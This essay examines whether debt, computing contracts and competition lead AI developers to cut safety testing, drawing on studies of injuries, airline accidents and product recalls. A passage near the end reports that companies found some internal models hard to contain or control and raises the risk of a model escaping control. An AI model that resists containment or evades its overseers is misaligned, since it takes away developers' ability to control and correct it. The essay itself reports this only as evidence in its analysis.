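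Simply comparing indebted companies with others would prove little. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good collateral, so companies that use it may have both more injuries and more debt. Bad managers may both cause accidents and lose money. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years, after allowing for changes in its industry and state. They also found that a company's past debt predicted its injuries but its future debt didn't, which suggests that the injuries weren't causing the borrowing.

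Something else could still have changed at these companies at the same time, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

| Event | Companies affected | Effect on their cash |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary US tax cut, from 2004, on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | More |
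| The credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Those with large debts due within a year | Less |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | More when oil was expensive |

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially at companies with more debt. A typical rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8–12%. The oil test is the weakest because it covers only 19 companies. But the three events mostly affected different companies, so the same coincidence would have had to happen three times to explain all the results.

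The credit crisis is the closest match for the situation of an AI company that has to refinance. Companies had set their repayment dates before lenders stopped lending, so those with debts due in 2008 weren't necessarily worse run than the rest. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, used the same crisis to study product recalls. Companies with more debt due when it began were more likely to recall a product and did so more often. Companies with more debt also had more frequent and more severe recalls outside the crisis. Recalls are closer to the worry about AI than workplace injuries are, because a faulty product harms people outside the company.

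Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose after companies broke a loan covenant, which gives lenders more power over the borrower. The study attributes the rise to cost-cutting that lenders then impose. Companies often break covenants because business is already going badly, so lenders may not have caused all of the rise. Still, the result weighs against the idea that lenders would insist on more care if they had more control.

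### Airlines and supermarkets

Plane crashes are rare and kill customers, so they resemble serious AI accidents more than workplace injuries do. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An airline with an operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so it doesn't simply reflect some airlines having better managers.

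However, Rose measured profit before interest, which doesn't show how much debt an airline has, so this is evidence about struggling airlines rather than indebted ones. Rose also looked at how easily airlines could cover their interest payments, with mixed results. Contrary to the theory, small airlines that could cover their interest more easily reported more safety incidents.

Among the largest airlines, profitability had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that government inspectors may have constrained these airlines more tightly, or that they had less trouble raising money.

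BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Each 10% gap between profit and target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, possibly because small cuts are most tempting when they might be enough to reach the target. If the same is true of AI, a developer slightly behind its revenue plan before a share sale may be more dangerous than one in an open crisis.

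*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* measured the quality of airlines' service by lost baggage and late flights. Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, then improved in bankruptcy. This fits the idea that the debt payments themselves were hurting quality, because American bankruptcy law lets a company stop paying most of its old debts while it reorganises.

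Supermarkets give clearer evidence on the effects of debt. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. Matsa (2006), in *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Firm Behavior*, measured how often products were missing from the shelves of 9,500 stores, using about five million checks of individual products by government price collectors. After a buyout, stores ran out of products 9–13% more often. Shortages hadn't been rising at these stores beforehand, and products that suppliers delivered and restocked themselves were no more likely to run out. This suggests that the stores' own cutbacks caused the increase, rather than a general change in their customers or neighbourhoods.

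A buyout also brings new owners, who might have cut inventory even without the debt. Customers who find an empty shelf can go to another shop, so a store that cuts too far loses money itself. Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* gives the example of Safeway, which borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. The company saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates that the cut reduced its long-run profits by about $68 million.

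### When indebted companies took more care

Some studies have found the opposite. *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment in Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) used inspection records from 13 American industries between 1972 and 1987. Companies with more debt had safer workplaces, but only when their margins were fairly low. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that the study didn't compare each company with itself over time. The study also counted violations of safety rules rather than injuries. A company short of money might maintain its guard rails to pass inspections while cutting training that nobody inspects. An AI developer could similarly publish every test its policy requires but give its staff too little time to investigate the results.

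The effect of debt may depend on the law. In *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, Yang, Li and Wu (2023) found that more indebted manufacturers had more product failures in the United States but fewer in China. They argue that Chinese lenders have trouble enforcing their claims, so indebted companies there can keep investing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study of Chinese coal mines in which deaths rose with debt.

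Private-equity buyouts fit the theory less well. They usually add a lot of debt, yet Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw reported in 2017 that injury rates fell after buyouts. They attribute the fall to companies no longer having to meet short-term profit targets once they left the stock market. If so, shareholder pressure had harmed safety more than the new debt did.

How a company pays its chief executive may matter too. *CEO Inside Debt and Employee Workplace Safety* found fewer injuries at companies that owed their chief executives more in pensions and deferred pay. Such an executive is partly a lender to the company, and loses money if an accident ruins it. AI developers mostly reward their staff with shares, which rise in value if the company does very well and can't fall below zero.

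Differences in how much cash companies have explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) studied 6,229 French exporters and found that debt was associated with lower product quality only at companies that couldn't cover their current expenses from their own resources. A study that Cohn and Wardlaw cite found that debt affected airline accidents only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. If AI companies behave the same way, debt should make little difference to how carefully Alphabet and Microsoft test models, but it should be a greater concern at developers that need new money every year.

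### What carries over to AI

An AI developer's safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, and researching how to make models behave as intended. This work uses the same scarce researchers and chips as product development. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had disbanded the team earlier that month, before it signed its largest computing contracts.

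The chips used in a test often cost much less than the delay it causes. If a test used 5,000 chips for 30 days at $3 an hour each, the chips would cost $10.8 million. A new model that raised OpenAI's revenue by 10% would bring in about $400 million a month, so delaying it by a month would cost nearly 40 times as much as the chips. The studies of factories and supermarkets mostly describe companies that cut spending to save cash, but an AI developer would save little cash by cutting tests and would gain much more from finishing sooner.

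Mining is a useful comparison because a mine also loses money when it stops for safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices were high. At those times, an hour spent on safety cost more in lost production. Injuries fell when the mines' cash flow rose without production becoming more valuable. The danger from being busier generally outweighed the safety gained from having more money.

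AI developers have been in a position like that of a mine when prices are high. Customers want more computing than suppliers can provide, and a new model can win a large market. Waiting therefore means losing revenue, which would put pressure on a developer even if it had no debt. A fall in demand could reduce that pressure but add another by leaving the developer short of cash.

Another difference is who gets hurt. Dangerous workplaces eventually cost their owners money. Safety Solutions reports that British manufacturers that risked safety for quick productivity gains lost profits in the long run, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates had lower market values. An AI developer loses customers if its model gives bad answers, but it may lose much less if a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. No company could pay for the worst accidents. Developers'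 incentive to prevent such harm is already weak, so a given amount of financial pressure might do more damage than it did at the factories, though the available studies can't show how much more.

Government inspection could offset this, as it may have done for the largest airlines in Rose's study. AI developers face far less inspection than airlines, but governments can now take a model off the market, which makes careless release more expensive.

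### How long can a developer wait?

Suppose a developer finds a serious fault in a new model. How long it can afford to work on the fault depends on its cash and on how quickly the cash is running out:

months it can wait = cash ÷ (monthly payments − monthly income)

| Situation | Cash it can use | Monthly payments | Monthly income | Months it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $12 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | 12 |
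| New computing contracts begin | $12 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 6 |
| A rival also takes a quarter of its sales | $12 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | 4.8 |
| A lender also requires it to keep $4 billion in reserve | $8 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | 3.2 |

If the fault takes eight months to fix, the developer can wait that long only in the first situation, unless investors give it more money. A careful, well-run developer could still end up in the last situation. Only the last row involves a loan, and the contracts reduce how long the developer can wait by more than the loan does.

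Anthropic had almost no debt when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the industry, while Claude reached the public only in March 2023. Anthropic's shareholders could accept the delay because their investment had no repayment date.

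Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before release for safety reasons. The contracts it has signed since then would make such a pause far more expensive. According to its share-sale filing, Anthropic must pay for about $441 billion of computing even if it doesn't use it. It can leave some of these contracts if a supplier seriously breaches them, but a decision to hold back its own model wouldn't count as a supplier's breach.

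The lenders that finance its data centres have no say in that decision, and a delay would matter to them only if it interrupted the rent payments.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July.

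The cost of such an interruption depends mainly on what customers buy in the meantime. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, half of it from two models. If those models were unavailable for 19 days and customers bought nothing in their place, the developer would lose about $1.6 billion. If customers moved four-fifths of that spending to the developer's older models, it would lose about $0.3 billion.

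Anthropic came through the interruption in good financial health. Nearly all of the interruption fell in the first half of 2026, when the company's operations still brought in $3.93 billion of cash. Investors bought about $81 billion of its shares in November. A developer in that position can survive a pause of a few weeks.

A voluntary pause might cost more. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model that summer, at the government's request, so Anthropic's customers had fewer attractive alternatives. They could also blame the government for the disruption. If Anthropic had paused voluntarily while its rivals carried on, more customers might have left for good.

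A pause will also become more expensive as the computing contracts take effect. If Anthropic had to pay the $441 billion evenly over seven years, it would owe $63 billion a year, or about $3.3 billion every 19 days. Its $122 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover those payments for almost two years even with no revenue, though it would also have other bills. For now, debt-like commitments don't force Anthropic to release a model it considers unsafe. OpenAI is less able to afford a delay, because it spends about twice what it earns.

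### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

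These are employees' opinions and companies' statements of intent, so they are weak evidence about what either company will do when a large payment comes due. They do count against the simplest version of the theory, that financial pressure easily overcomes caution. Both companies had enormous commitments by then, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, so if that version were right, the models would probably have been on sale already. But the companies may also have been protecting themselves, since a model that escapes control could bring lawsuits or another government order.

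Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer can use such a model to write code and speed up its own research, but that brings in no money from customers. A company with plenty of cash could therefore keep a powerful model to itself for a long time, with few outsiders able to examine it. A company with large bills would have more reason to sell access. Debt could increase the danger from early release while reducing the danger from secret use, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

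### Haste without debt

If debt were the main reason for weak safety work, developers with little debt should have a clearly better record. They don't.

| Case | Finances at the time | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Money from investors, before its largest computing contracts | Squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week |
| Google, March 2025 | Very profitable, with little debt | Offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to users about three weeks before publishing a safety report |
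| xAI, July 2025 | Had just borrowed about $5 billion | Released Grok 4 without a safety report, then published one in August |

The Washington Post wrote in its report on the GPT-4o case that OpenAI wanted to meet a launch date it had already chosen. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy, stating that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

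The xAI case best fits the theory that indebted companies take less care, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for its late report. But Google's report was late too, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was already in a hurry before the loan. Late reports also don't prove that a company skipped the tests.

Competition can raise quality. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that competition from Wal-Mart reduced shortages at other supermarkets by about a third. Users of AI notice wrong answers and breakdowns almost as quickly as shoppers notice an empty shelf, so competition should push developers to fix them. But few users can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so developers gain little business from preventing it better.

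Pressure from the stock market can have a similar effect to debt. Caskey and Ozel reported in 2017 that injuries were more common at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers cut safety to meet them. Anthropic has faced that pressure since it went public in November 2026, although its unusual board gives it some protection. Founders can also have non-financial reasons to hurry, such as a belief that the world will be safer if a careful company leads the race.

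These causes can strengthen each other. Competition determines how much a developer loses by waiting, and fixed payments limit how much loss it can bear. A company with no debt may be able to absorb the loss from a month's delay, and a company with no rivals may lose nothing, but the same delay may ruin a company with both debt and rivals. A study that looked for the effect of debt on its own could miss this interaction.

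### Will lenders and insurers ask for more care?

Anyone who stands to lose money from an AI accident has some reason to prevent it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed lenders that a regulator can interrupt a developer's revenue overnight. A careful lender might now ask how a developer tests its models.

Insurers are better placed to do this, because they pay for accidents directly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The paper calls for insurers to do something similar for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by testing them and charging more to cover riskier ones.

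Insurers are not doing much of this yet. Trout and colleagues find that ordinary policies that don't mention AI cover most of the risk from AI agents, so insurers neither measure that risk nor charge for it. Some are now excluding AI from their policies. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the business that used the model, and it doesn't make the system safer. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could also cause claims worldwide at once. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and would benefit from a larger market, but insurers are indeed adding exclusions.

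A lender could require a borrower to carry insurance against AI accidents, which would give the borrower some reason to meet the insurer's safety tests. That works only if an insurer is willing to sell the policy. For the largest accidents, Trout and colleagues suggest that developers may need to insure one another through a jointly owned company, with governments covering losses beyond that. The members would then have a financial reason to watch each other's safety work, but because they are competitors, each might be reluctant to let the others look closely.

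### What a bust could do to safety work

Technology companies cut some of their AI ethics and safety teams the last time their shares fell sharply. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Microsoft was profitable enough to pay for the team easily.

The closest parallel to a supermarket buyout in the technology industry is Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, which left the company with about $13 billion of debt. Twitter soon cut around half its staff, including most of a team that studied the harms of its algorithms. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30%, and the engineers among them by 80%. Musk blamed the layoffs on the company's losses, but he had also wanted looser moderation before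 the purchase, so the debt doesn't fully explain the cuts.

A bust would also slow the development of new models, so the size of the safety budget relative to spending on capabilities matters too. Suppose a developer spends 100 on making its models more capable and 10 on safety. Safety spending would rise relative to capability spending if a bust reduced these to 50 and 7, but fall if it reduced them to 50 and 3. Managers who need revenue quickly will probably protect the work that brings it in, which makes the second outcome more likely at a developer close to failure.

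Safety researchers could find it easier to get computing power when customer demand is low. A developer with a take-or-pay contract must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so lending idle chips to the safety team costs little more than the electricity. During a shortage, lending them could also mean giving up revenue. The extra computing power would help only if the developer had kept its safety researchers.

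A crash in AI shares could reduce safety research at both AI developers and independent organisations in the same year, even if the independent organisations had never borrowed anything. Donors whose wealth comes from technology shares pay for much of the independent research. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants it had already promised, including some for AI safety.

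### How to test the link

Herrera (2026) warns in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that investment in AI may grow faster than governments' ability to oversee it, but the paper is conceptual and tests no hypothesis with data. A direct test of whether indebted companies take less care would follow the same developers for several years. For each model release, it would record how long testers had, how much computing they used, and whether the company postponed the launch when they found a problem. It would then compare these records with the payments the developer owed over the next year as a share of its cash and expected income. Those payments should include computing contracts, because counting only loans would make Anthropic look almost free of obligations.

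Comparing each developer with itself over time would remove lasting differences, such as a founder's attitude to risk. Researchers would also need an event that changes a developer's payments without changing its models, which is harder to find. A delayed data centre postpones OpenAI's payments, which start only when the capacity opens, but it also leaves the company with fewer chips, which could itself slow testing. A sudden credit squeeze, as in 2008, would be a better test, because researchers could compare developers that had to raise money in the month it began with those that had raised it shortly before.

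With so few developers, any such study could detect only large differences. Suppose testing lasts 60 days on average and typically varies by about 30 days between releases. A study comparing 20 releases under heavy financial pressure with 20 under light pressure could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 days or more, nearly half the testing period. Detecting a difference of 5.6%, the size of the effect on injuries that Cohn and Wardlaw found, would take about 1,250 releases in each group. Even a careful study that found no difference therefore could not rule out an effect as large as the one in American workplaces.

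Developers also choose what to disclose, so a developer under financial pressure might publish less about its tests and look safer than it is. Rose had the same problem with airline incidents, because a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one. Researchers would need the dates and results of tests from every developer, including tests of models that were never released.
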